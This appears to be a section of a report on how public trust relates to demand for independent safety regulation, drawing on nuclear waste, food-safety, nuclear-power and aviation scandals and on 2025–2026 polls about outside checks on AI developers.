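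Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, report telephone surveys of more than 3,300 people in Nevada, Southern California, Phoenix and the country as a whole. In autumn 1989, 69% of Nevadans said they would vote against the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain and 14% said they would vote for it. How people said they would vote was closely correlated with whether they trusted the US Department of Energy to disclose any accidents or serious problems promptly and fully.

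| Trusts the department to disclose problems | Respondents | Would vote against the store |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagrees | 204 | 91.7% |
| Somewhat disagrees | 118 | 85.6% |
| Neutral | 6 | 66.7% |
| Somewhat agrees | 63 | 65.1% |
| Strongly agrees | 21 | 33.3% |

The lowest figure comes from only 21 people. Of all 84 people who trusted the department to be open about accidents, 48 (57%) would still have voted against the waste store, compared with 89% of those who distrusted it.

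Their feelings about the store predicted their votes about as well. Before the other questions, the interviewers had asked people for the first words or images that came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste store. Only 1% of the 10,000 associations they collected were classed as positive. People then rated how negative or positive their own images were. Of those who rated their first image very negative, 91% would have voted against the store, compared with 39% of the 28 people who rated theirs very positive. One would expect this if trust and opposition both expressed a general feeling about nuclear waste.

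Flynn, Mertz and colleagues used a structural model in *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Facility* to work out how these attitudes fitted together. In such a model, researchers draw arrows between attitudes to show what they think influences what, and a computer estimates the strength of each arrow from the survey answers. The study used the 291 Nevadans, out of 500, who had answered every relevant question. The arrow from trust to perceived risk had a standardised coefficient of −0.82, while the direct arrow from trust to opposition was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the model, trust therefore lowered opposition almost entirely by making the facility seem less dangerous.

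Two features of the model limit that conclusion. Flynn and colleagues chose the direction of the arrows themselves. The model fitted the data well, but one with an arrow running from perceived risk to trust might have done so too. They also measured perceived risk partly by how negative people's first image of the store was. Some of the −0.82 may therefore reflect a link between trust and a general dislike of nuclear waste, rather than between trust and judgements of how likely accidents are.

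*Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, a 1990 study of 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide, found that willingness to accept the repository depended on its perceived risks, especially to future generations, and that perceived risk depended partly on trust in the Department of Energy. In the study's model, expecting new jobs and public revenue had no significant effect on opposition, while expecting the repository to scare off tourists and harm Nevada's reputation increased it. Nearly three-quarters of the Nevadans surveyed wanted the state to keep fighting the project even if it meant turning down benefits from the federal government.

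Nevadans also distrusted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was supposed to check the department. When Slovic and colleagues asked them whom they trusted to do what was right about Yucca Mountain, the state's governor came first, and the department, the commission and Congress came last. Trust in both the department and the commission fell between 1989 and 1991, and the share of Nevadans who would vote against the store rose to 80%. In the 1989 survey, 74% also supported a state law that made it illegal to store high-level waste in Nevada. This fits the prediction, drawn from the model of Aghion and colleagues, that people who distrust both the builder and the regulator will prefer blunt measures. But support for a ban does not show whether the same people would have accepted the store under inspectors they trusted.

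Most technical experts thought that deep burial was safe, and many blamed the opposition on ignorance. Yet the department also ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, whose leaks were expected to cost more than $150 billion to clean up. Nevadans could have had good reason to distrust the department even if they were wrong about the danger of the store. In that case, more data on the rock under the mountain would have done little to persuade them. Slovic and colleagues thought that public relations would not create trust either, but that strict and competent regulation, with more public involvement and local control, might.

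### Support for regulation

Studies of public attitudes to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms, show that people can accept a technology and still want it regulated. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie's 2004 survey of 1,536 Americans was the first national one on the subject. Most respondents knew little about nanotechnology but expected more benefit than harm from it. But they had little trust in business leaders to keep the health risks low. In a 2005 study, Macoubrie gave participants information about the technology and asked them to discuss it. Most thought a ban would be an overreaction, but few thought voluntary industry standards would be enough. If a general feeling about a technology determined people's other views of it, it would be hard to explain why these people liked nanotechnology but distrusted the companies and wanted government rules.

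*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies of energy and environmental policy that measured trust in industry and support for rules in the same people. Rhodes and colleagues found in 2017 that people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of regulations on the supply of gasoline. Dietz and colleagues found in 2007 that people with less trust in industry were more supportive of rules limiting the use of fossil fuels. Harring found in 2018 that people who distrusted commercial actors were more in favour of punitive environmental policies. These results are closer to what the suppression hypothesis claims than anything from Yucca Mountain, because they relate support for rules to trust in the companies that the rules would bind.

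Trust in government has the opposite relationship to support for rules in the same field. According to Bullock and colleagues, people who trust the government are more willing to support environmental taxes and regulations, even ones that cost them money. In a 2019 study, Fairbrother and colleagues found the same for trust in politicians and support for taxes on fossil fuels. A survey that combined trust in companies and trust in government into a single score could therefore miss both effects. If support for a rule correlates at −0.3 with trust in companies and at 0.3 with trust in government, its correlation with the average of the two is zero.

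Political outlook could account for part of this evidence. People on the left often distrust big business and favour regulation for reasons that have little to do with any particular company, so the two attitudes would go together even if neither affected the other. Fuel rules also differ from AI safety checks. Everyone knows that a fuel company pollutes in the normal course of business, and the public has to judge whether it would cut its pollution without being made to. An AI evaluator looks for dangers that may not exist and that the developer itself may not have noticed. Someone who doubts that oil companies would sacrifice profits could still trust an AI developer to look for faults in its own product.

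Knowledge may also matter more for policy than for perceived risk. Pauer and colleagues describe three studies by See, published in 2009, on student loans and environmental pollution. Participants who felt they knew little relied more on trust when deciding whether to support a policy, the same pattern Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported for risk. A proposed rule may be harder to judge than a familiar danger because people have to guess how the rule would work. Most people know far less about model evaluations than about chatbots, so they may have little besides trust to go on when a pollster asks about evaluations.

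### Whether trust is the cause

Poortinga and Pidgeon used three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food to test whether trust in regulators leads people to accept a technology or only reflects their general feeling about it. They found that people's overall good or bad feeling accounted for much of the relationship between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance. They concluded that trust was an indicator of acceptance rather than its cause.

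Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported something similar with trust in the central role. In their data, hazards that seemed risky also seemed to bring few benefits, but this link weakened when they held trust fixed. Each result seems to identify the attitude that drives the others. But when several attitudes are closely related, holding any one of them fixed weakens the links between the rest. Suppose that feeling, trust and perceived safety all correlate with one another at 0.6. Holding feeling fixed reduces the correlation between trust and safety to

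(0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.375

Holding trust fixed reduces the correlation between feeling and safety by exactly the same amount. The calculation treats all three attitudes alike, so it cannot show which came first. Poortinga and Pidgeon's evidence shows that trust need not be the cause, but it doesn't show that trust has no effect.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a different objection, that trust explains only a small part of the differences in how much risk people see. He reasoned that people can trust experts and still believe that science does not know everything about a hazard. In the survey by Pauer and colleagues, people's average trust and average perceived risk correlated at −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in perceived risk between people.

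His point exposes a gap in the formula used earlier to illustrate support for checks, which assumes that a developer who takes proper care never causes harm. Let k be the chance of harm from a careful developer. A person then supports a check when

[(1 − t) × h + t × k] × g × L > c

In the original example, h is 0.1, g is 0.5, L is 100 and c is 1. Someone who puts t at 0.9 opposes the check because she expects it to prevent a loss of only 0.5, which is less than c. If she also thinks that even a careful developer has a 0.05 chance of causing harm, she expects the check to prevent a loss of 2.75, so she supports it. Lowering her trust to 0.5 raises that expected loss only to 3.75. Trust matters much less once people believe that good intentions and competence are not enough to prevent harm, and many people could believe this of AI.

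Part of the difference between the link of −0.82 at Yucca Mountain and one that explains 5% of the variation comes from the statistical method. A structural model combines several questions into each attitude and allows for errors in the answers, which makes links look stronger than they do in simple correlations. The hazards also differ. Pauer and colleagues found that the correlation between trust and perceived risk varied considerably from one hazard to another, and in Viklund's study it was strongest for nuclear risks. Siegrist (2021) reviews the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and replies to the critics that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people surveyed.

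Surveys that question the same people twice can at least show which attitude came first. Pauer and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Visschers and Siegrist in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. The accident cannot have caused the earlier trust, but a long-standing liking for nuclear power could have produced both the trust and the calmer response. Siegrist accepts that most of the research consists of surveys that provide limited information about causes. He calls for more experiments, including ones that test whether trust results from people's attitudes.

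### How far the results carry over to AI

Bullock and colleagues used the studies of energy and the environment to predict that people who trust AI companies would support regulating AI less, and people who trust government would support it more. The surveys of hazards also suggest that trust in regulators should make AI seem somewhat safer, including to people who feel they know a lot about it. All these studies suggest that trust would be modestly linked to views of AI in most populations, but the link could be much stronger if AI acquires a reputation like that of nuclear waste.

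Pauer and colleagues did not include AI among their 33 hazards, but they did include social media, probably the closest of them to a chatbot. Participants encountered social media more often than any other hazard, and smoking was the only one they felt they knew more about. Their average confidence in the authorities regulating social media was 2.8 out of 7, the third lowest of all the hazards. They rated its risk at 4.4, compared with an average of 3.9 for all the hazards. Social media was widely used even though people had little confidence in its regulators. If AI follows the same course, how many people use a developer's products will be a poor guide to whether the public thinks someone is checking them properly.

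The comparison with Yucca Mountain is weaker. Nobody used the waste store, and Nevadans gave up little by opposing it. Flynn and colleagues estimated that the project, even at its peak, would be perhaps half of one percent of the size of Nevada's visitor economy. So the fact that promised jobs did not win people over does not show that the public puts safety ahead of benefits in general. AI users may have much more to lose from a check that delays a medical tool or a better assistant. Nevadans were also deciding about one place, and they could hope to stop the project altogether. The public is unlikely to be able to vote AI out of existence, so it will mostly demand conditions on how companies may build and sell it. Surveys about gasoline rules are closer to that choice than a vote on a waste store is.

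Opinion was lopsided in Nevada, and it is lopsided on AI in the other direction, with a large majority in favour of checks. This limits how strongly opinion can correlate with trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies and 9% opposed independent safety standards. Even if all the opponents trusted the leaders, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers would be only about 0.56. A correlation of 0.2 would be more than a third of that maximum, although trust would seem to explain just 4% of the variation.

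## Scandals that led to independent regulators

Scandals show how demand for checks changes when trust breaks, which a single survey cannot capture. If the suppression hypothesis is right, the public should have asked for few checks while it trusted the makers of a dangerous product or the officials in charge of it, and demand should have jumped once people were hurt. The histories of British beef, Japanese nuclear power and an American airliner only partly follow that sequence. All three industries already had a public regulator, so the scandals raised the question of whether it was independent enough.

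### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in Britain in 1986. Ministers spent much of the next decade telling the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, causing a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. The government had believed the risk to people was remote and had worried about causing alarm, but the inquiry judged its campaign of reassurance a mistake.

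How much the public trusted officials during those years is uncertain. A health minister told Parliament that the Ministry of Agriculture, which was responsible for both food safety and the farming industry, had run no surveys of public confidence like those that began in 2001 (Hansard, 2002). Trust was probably declining before 1996. In *Food safety*, Godlee (1997) listed earlier scares over salmonella in eggs, pesticides and food additives, and wrote that attempts to restore confidence had increasingly misfired. David Clark, a Labour minister, recalled that he had proposed a food standards agency about ten years earlier and that the Conservative government of the time had derided the idea (Hansard, 1997). High trust therefore cannot fully explain why reform took so long.

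Smith, Young and Gibson (1999), in *How now, mad‐cow?*, had just surveyed meat consumers in central Scotland when the mad cow announcement came, and they questioned 50 of them again within three days. These consumers had less trust in their sources of information than before, but their faith in the products and control measures was mixed. The comparison is unusually clean because it follows the same people, though the sample was small and three days is too short to show a lasting change.

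In March 1997, weeks before a general election, the Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to plan the new regulator. The Conservatives had proposed a food safety council under an adviser. According to Times Higher Education's *Crumbs of comfort*, most public interest groups dismissed that proposal because it was still based on the assumption that the public was overanxious or ignorant. James's summary, reproduced in the University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency*, cites many national surveys showing that the public had lost confidence in the safety of British food. He blamed secrecy and the influence of political and industrial interests, and argued that educating consumers does not reduce distrust without structural change. He based his plan loosely on the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, partly because the public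 trusted it.

*The Food Standards Agency* (UK Government, 1998) set out the government's own version of the plan. The agency would propose laws, commission research and step in where local enforcement failed, while local authorities kept their inspectors. It could also publish its advice, and ministers who rejected that advice would have to explain why. The plan did not promise perfect safety, since the government thought consumers were unlikely to pay for the highest level theoretically possible. The reform fit the problem closely because it separated the old ministry's two conflicting duties.

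The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. By early 2002, according to Hansard, 71% of consumers had heard of it and about 80% of those trusted it, or 57% of all consumers. Trust fell in May 2013, a few months after tests found horse meat in products sold as beef. That November, WiredGov reported, 82% had heard of the agency and 58% of those trusted it, or 48% of everyone. The agency's *Food and You 2 wave 11 key findings*, based on a summer 2025 survey of 5,898 adults, reports that 79% of those who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job. Changes in the questions and samples rule out a precise comparison, but the agency seems to have won trust early, lost some and regained it.

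People could trust the Food Standards Agency without being sure that it was independent. In its *Public attitudes tracker wave 18*, a survey of 2,080 adults in May 2019, 65% thought it highly likely that the agency would act to protect the public in a food poisoning outbreak, but only 46% thought it highly likely that the agency was impartial.

### Fukushima and the Nuclear Regulation Authority

For decades, Japanese officials and power companies acted as though a severe nuclear accident would not happen, an attitude critics later called the "safety myth". In 1990 a government safety commission issued design guidelines saying that operators did not need to plan for a long loss of all mains and backup power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused such a loss at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

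The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, in a review ten years later, blamed what it called "homework style" regulation. The regulator set tasks, the operator completed them, and everyone treated a pass as a guarantee of safety. Alternatively, the regulator can set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and leave the operator to work out how to achieve it. Homework-style regulation can be extremely strict about listed hazards and do nothing about unlisted ones, so public demand for stricter rules alone would not have fixed the problem.

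The regulator was also close to the industry. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, staff moved between regulatory and industry jobs, and operators could choose whether to follow some regulations, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture*. Two investigations, one by a commission that the Japanese parliament appointed and one privately funded, concluded that the accident was preventable.

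Public trust in Japan's nuclear regulation was already low before the Fukushima accident. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) reports that only 19% of respondents to a national survey in January 2007 felt that existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power. Earlier accidents, including one that killed two workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, had damaged confidence. Yet the regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted the industry when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. Low trust had not led to reform, which the suppression hypothesis alone does not explain.

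Many people seem to have doubted the rules but put up with the reactors. Kitada (2013) reviewed 30 years of Japanese polls and found that the share of people who wanted to reduce or abolish nuclear power stayed between 20% and 30%. Taylor-Gooby's account of resignation, in which people without influence rely on institutions they doubt, could explain this. Poortinga and colleagues raise another possibility, that environmental groups had little access to policymakers. If so, support for better checks might have existed for years without anyone to press for them.

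Opinion shifted over several months. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* reports that in April 2011, a month after the accident, 51% of respondents in one poll still wanted to keep nuclear power at its current level, while 30% wanted less and 11% wanted none. Four to six months after the accident, Kitada found, 70% wanted to reduce or abolish it. The first study links the shift to critical reporting on industry malpractice and missed safety warnings. People were also learning more about the contamination during those months, so the timing alone does not establish whether the regulatory scandal mattered more than the accident itself.

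Distrust then spread from the regulators to the technology itself. In July 2011 Poortinga and colleagues found that the share who thought the rules sufficient had fallen from 19% to 9%. The share willing to support new nuclear stations if they were safer had fallen from 41% to 30%. People who only wanted better inspection should have been as willing as before to accept a safer plant, so some respondents may have stopped believing that anyone could make one safe.

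Britain reacted quite differently. The share of Britons who wanted to close all nuclear stations immediately was 13% in 2010 and 11% in August 2011, although the first survey was face to face and the second was online. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the causes of the accident were unlikely to arise in Britain. That would fit Eiser and White's view that people interpret bad news according to what they already believe.

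Japan's parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and attached it to the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its commissioners. The authority can apply new safety standards to old reactors, and a closed reactor cannot restart without its approval. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. The authority has stronger powers than Britain's Food Standards Agency, which mostly advises and publishes.

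The evidence on whether trust returned is indirect. According to ERIA, an economic research institute for East Asia, the share of Japanese who trusted local government for information about a disaster was 32.5% before the accident, 21.3% three months after it and 16.1% a year later. Support for nuclear power has recovered more. In December 2025, 44.7% of respondents favoured restarting reactors and 26.1% were opposed, according to Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025). High fuel prices could explain this without any change in trust. A survey reported in 2025 by JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, suggests that much of the acceptance is grudging. Only 18.3% wanted to increase nuclear power or keep it at its pre-accident level, and another 39.8% wanted to use it for the time being.

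Japan's new, independent nuclear regulator had already cleared two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant that belongs to the company that ran Fukushima. Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025) reported that 61% of people living within 30 kilometres of the plant still thought the conditions for a restart had not been met. Their doubts may have been about the company, the evacuation plans or the regulator itself.

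### The 737 MAX and the 2020 aircraft law

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*). In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

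The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe. But American law let it delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. This was well known in the industry, but few passengers had any reason to know about it. In October 2018, just over three weeks before the aircraft's first crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate even more. The public had not asked for this change, and few people outside the industry noticed it.

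This is the clearest case in which demand for oversight went untested because people assumed that checks existed. A passenger who boarded a 737 MAX in 2018 would have behaved the same way whether she trusted Boeing or distrusted Boeing but trusted the FAA. A poll asking whether she wanted aircraft inspected would have found overwhelming support, but it would not have measured whether the inspections were any good. She overestimated g, the chance in the earlier formula that the overseer would catch a problem in time. This mistake makes people more willing to pay for the existing check and less likely to look for a better one.

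After the House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months, its Democratic staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says the report found mistaken engineering assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that the investigators found FAA managers siding with Boeing over their own technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that a fault in the aircraft, if left unfixed, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft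 keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress reformed the existing certification system instead of creating a new body. On the day of the report, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said he would propose a law to reform certification, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December with support from both parties. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do its checking inside manufacturers, and it sets penalties for managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that could affect safety in the way the 737 MAX software did. Company employees still do much of the checking, so the Act strengthened an arrangement like the one embedded AI evaluators are now trying out, except that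 in aviation a regulator can refuse to certify the product.

Congress had focused the Act mainly on design certification, because that was where the 737 MAX had gone wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Laws that follow a scandal tend to address the failure that caused it, and this one seems to have left a weakness in manufacturing unaddressed.

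Public trust in flying held up better than might be expected. In early 2024, soon after that incident, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 71% of Americans thought air travel was safe. A year later the figure was 64%, but a mid-air collision near Washington had just killed 67 people. Neither figure measures trust in the FAA's certification work specifically. The number of people still flying doesn't measure it either, because passengers rarely choose a flight by the type of aircraft.

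### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A scandal that damages trust in a regulator might also make people suspicious of what that regulator approves next. The first shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in autumn 1996, a few months after the British announcement about BSE. By February 1999, a MORI survey for the British government had found that 57% of the public were concerned about the production of modified food and 54% about BSE, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). BSE had by then killed about 40 people in Britain, and nobody had identified a death from modified food. Most respondents did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. A private MORI poll for ministers, reported by The Independent, found that only 35% trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology.

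The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Rules from 2003 require sellers to label food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM, even if processing has removed all the modified DNA. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety. Of the 28 members, 17 did so for their whole territory and two more for part of it.

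Scientists have mostly been less concerned. The European Commission's own 2010 review of more than 130 research projects found that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventional plant breeding. In 2016, the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops on the market were more dangerous to human health than other crops. Environmental results were more mixed. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer of the weeds and seeds that support wildlife in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in fields of modified maize. The difference came from how farmers used weedkillers on the crops.

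On one reading, the demand for oversight of genetically modified crops was misplaced. European rules from 2001 covered crops modified by inserting genes but exempted those altered by older methods, such as radiation. Two plants that resisted the same weedkiller could therefore face very different checks, even if they raised the same problems for wildlife. The EU also set up an independent scientific body, the European Food Safety Authority, in 2002. Even when it assessed a crop favourably, member governments repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to approve it, so the decision fell to the Commission. Judged by the tests for calibrated demand, the rules depended more on how a crop was made than on the danger it posed, and having a competent body assess the crops made little difference.

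Another reading is that people had good reason to doubt what the same institutions told them. British officials, for example, had presented beef as safe when the risk was only thought to be remote. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne et al., 2001) studied attitudes in Britain, France, Spain, Germany and Italy. According to Lancaster University's summary of the study, neither ignorance nor a wish for zero risk explained public resistance to these technologies. People took it for granted that science could not predict every effect of a new technology, and they wanted expert institutions to admit this and take it into account. Wynne said in Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002) that the conflict came from how institutions handled the issue, not from the technology.

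Suppose that 2% of new foods are dangerous, and that officials always call a safe food safe. Honest and careful officials also call 5% of dangerous foods safe, while officials under industry influence do so for 50%. If careful officials approve a food, the chance that it is dangerous is (0.02 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98), or about 0.1%. If officials under industry influence approve it, the chance is about 1%. Learning that the officials are unreliable should therefore make a person about ten times as worried, but still less worried than if she had heard no assurance, when the chance was 2%. Distrust of officials is a reason to discount their assurance and to want a second opinion, but it is not evidence that the product is harmful. Once independent scientists have given that second opinion, the distrust alone cannot justify a ban.

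Two further facts make it doubtful that BSE explains most of the resistance. In April 1997, more than four years before Austria found its first case of BSE, over 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Based on a survey in 32 European countries, Nanowerk News' *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reported that the crisis of confidence that followed BSE and other regulatory failures had faded, while entrenched views about modified food remained. If distrust of regulators had been the main cause, opposition should have eased as trust recovered. But by then the labels and bans may have taught people to see modified food as suspect.

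Benefits probably mattered too. Europeans widely supported genetic modification in medicine, where they could see what they gained, but modified crops mostly offered savings to farmers. However, the institutions that had misjudged BSE were responsible for food, while other bodies licensed medicines, so distrust of the food institutions could also explain the difference. People who valued the products little had almost nothing to lose from strict rules, so supporting them may have been reasonable even if the rules did little for safety.

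### The scandals that produced no regulator

A study that starts with new regulators and traces them back to scandals will miss the scandals that did not lead to one. If trust collapsed after 60 of every 100 scandals, and 10 of those collapses led to a new regulator, every new regulator would follow a collapse in trust, but five out of six collapses would not lead to a regulator. Britain, for example, did not create a food agency after the salmonella-in-eggs scandal of the 1980s. Japan did set up a new nuclear regulator in 2001, after the Tokaimura accident, but placed it inside the ministry that promoted the industry.

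Politicians and experts also shaped the reforms at least as much as the public did. James had to design an agency because the Labour leadership wanted a clear commitment before an election. More than 630 organisations and individuals answered the government's consultation on his plan. Their replies showed widespread support, according to Hansard, but people who write to a ministry are not a representative sample of the public. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, also called for real change. According to the government's 1998 plan, the loss of confidence had damaged food and farming businesses, and many of them welcomed an independent agency. In the United States, Congress moved from encouraging delegation to restricting it in 26 months, after an investigation by its own members.

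Public anger may still have been necessary, because it gave politicians a reason to act on plans that others had already drawn up. The polls from these years cannot show whether it was, because pollsters seldom asked people whether they wanted someone else to do the inspections.

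## Opinion polls on AI developers and outside safety checks

Pollsters have asked Americans and Britons whether someone other than the maker should check AI products, a question they seldom asked about beef, nuclear reactors or airliners. Large majorities say yes, and few people trust the companies. It is less clear how firm that support is, or whether the minority who trust the companies care less about checks.

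### Trust and support in the Quinnipiac poll

Quinnipiac polled 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). It found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 45% had none. Two days after the interviews ended, President Trump announced a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would police themselves. The agreement includes safety assessments by third parties but no new federal rules. The poll found that 86% supported a requirement to meet independent standards, but the question did not offer a voluntary alternative, so some of them might have been content with that deal.

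The 9% who opposed the standards cannot be a majority of the people who trust AI leaders, but another 5% gave no opinion. Even if all 14 points came from the 24% who trust the leaders, the rest of that group must have supported the standards:

24 + 86 − 100 = 10

Those 10 points represent 42% of the people who trust AI leaders. If both percentages were too high by the full margin of error, the minimum would be 3 points out of 20.5, or 15%. Judging by their answers, some people who trust AI leaders still want outside checks.

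At the other extreme, everyone who trusts the leaders would have supported the standards, along with 82% of other people. Support among people who trust the leaders could therefore be anywhere from 58 points lower to 18 points higher than among other people.

The guaranteed minimum support among people who trust the leaders falls quickly as the proposal gets stricter. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked what AI companies in the US should do about the pace of development. Of the respondents, 47% thought they should slow down and 30% thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. These groups total 77%, and 24% of respondents trust the leaders, so the overlap could be as small as 1 percentage point, or 4% of those who trust the leaders. The 30% who wanted a stop could all be people who distrust the leaders. The poll therefore rules out the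 simplest version of the suppression hypothesis, in which people who trust a company see no need for standards, but it leaves open whether trust makes people want milder ones.

Pollsters also differ in how they ask about trust. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans to rate the leaders of major AI companies. A question about trustworthiness "in general" invites a judgement of character. Someone could think a chief executive is honest but doubt that his company can control its models, and so have good reason to want an inspector. Disliking a company is also different from distrusting it. According to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants.

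### British answers

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a survey of 1,928 UK adults that Parker's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ran in late 2025. It found that 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 89% thought it important to regulate AI independently. Even if everyone in the 51% thought independent regulation important, so did at least 78% of the remaining respondents (38 of 49 percentage points), who trusted the companies or took no side.

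The survey's question about trust covered large technology companies in general and mentioned social media companies, so it does not measure trust in AI developers specifically. It is also easy for respondents to call something important, and only 1% said independent regulation was not important at all. But support stayed high on more specific questions. Mandatory safety testing had 82% support, which means at least 63% of the people who did not express distrust supported it. Parker uses the results to argue for binding rules, and the institute had an interest in the subject before it ran the survey.

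An earlier British survey suggests that checks may increase trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in a survey two years earlier. People don't always predict their own feelings well, but if these respondents are right, some people in a well-regulated country will trust AI because of the regulation. High trust there would therefore not show that the public would be happy without the rules.

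### How the wording changes the answer

Verasight, an American survey company, polled 1,690 US adults in June 2026 and found slightly broader support than Quinnipiac did. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 11% opposed it. These figures total 100%, so nobody counted as undecided. Other questions in the survey let people answer that they were not sure or did not know enough, and between 33% and 56% did. Many of the 89% may have had no view on independent review before they were polled.

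AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, depending on the alternative offered. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The 4.2-point margin of error does not account for differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. The institute may hope for high numbers, but the spread is informative because it put all eight versions to the same sample.

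The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* used a more neutral question. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania centre asked 1,330 US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. With three reasonable answers, people who tend to agree with the interviewer get no hint about which to choose.

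| Poll | Option for more control | Alternative | For | Against | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent review before release | Oppose | 89% | 11% | none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent standards, even if slower | Oppose | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
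| AI Policy Institute | Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | About right or too much | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | National-security testing | Oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Support for the temporary ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A headline that most voters want a ban would be accurate about the first question but misleading about public opinion. Support for compulsory independent checks similarly fell from 86% or 89% to 65% when Americans could choose voluntary ones. That is still a majority, but a smaller one than the news usually reports.

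Some people agree with almost any rule that sounds sensible, but this habit cannot explain the size of the 86% majority that supported the standards in the Quinnipiac poll. If a fifth of respondents would say yes to anything, about 83% of the rest must have supported the standards. The rest would be evenly split only if 72% of respondents would say yes to anything.

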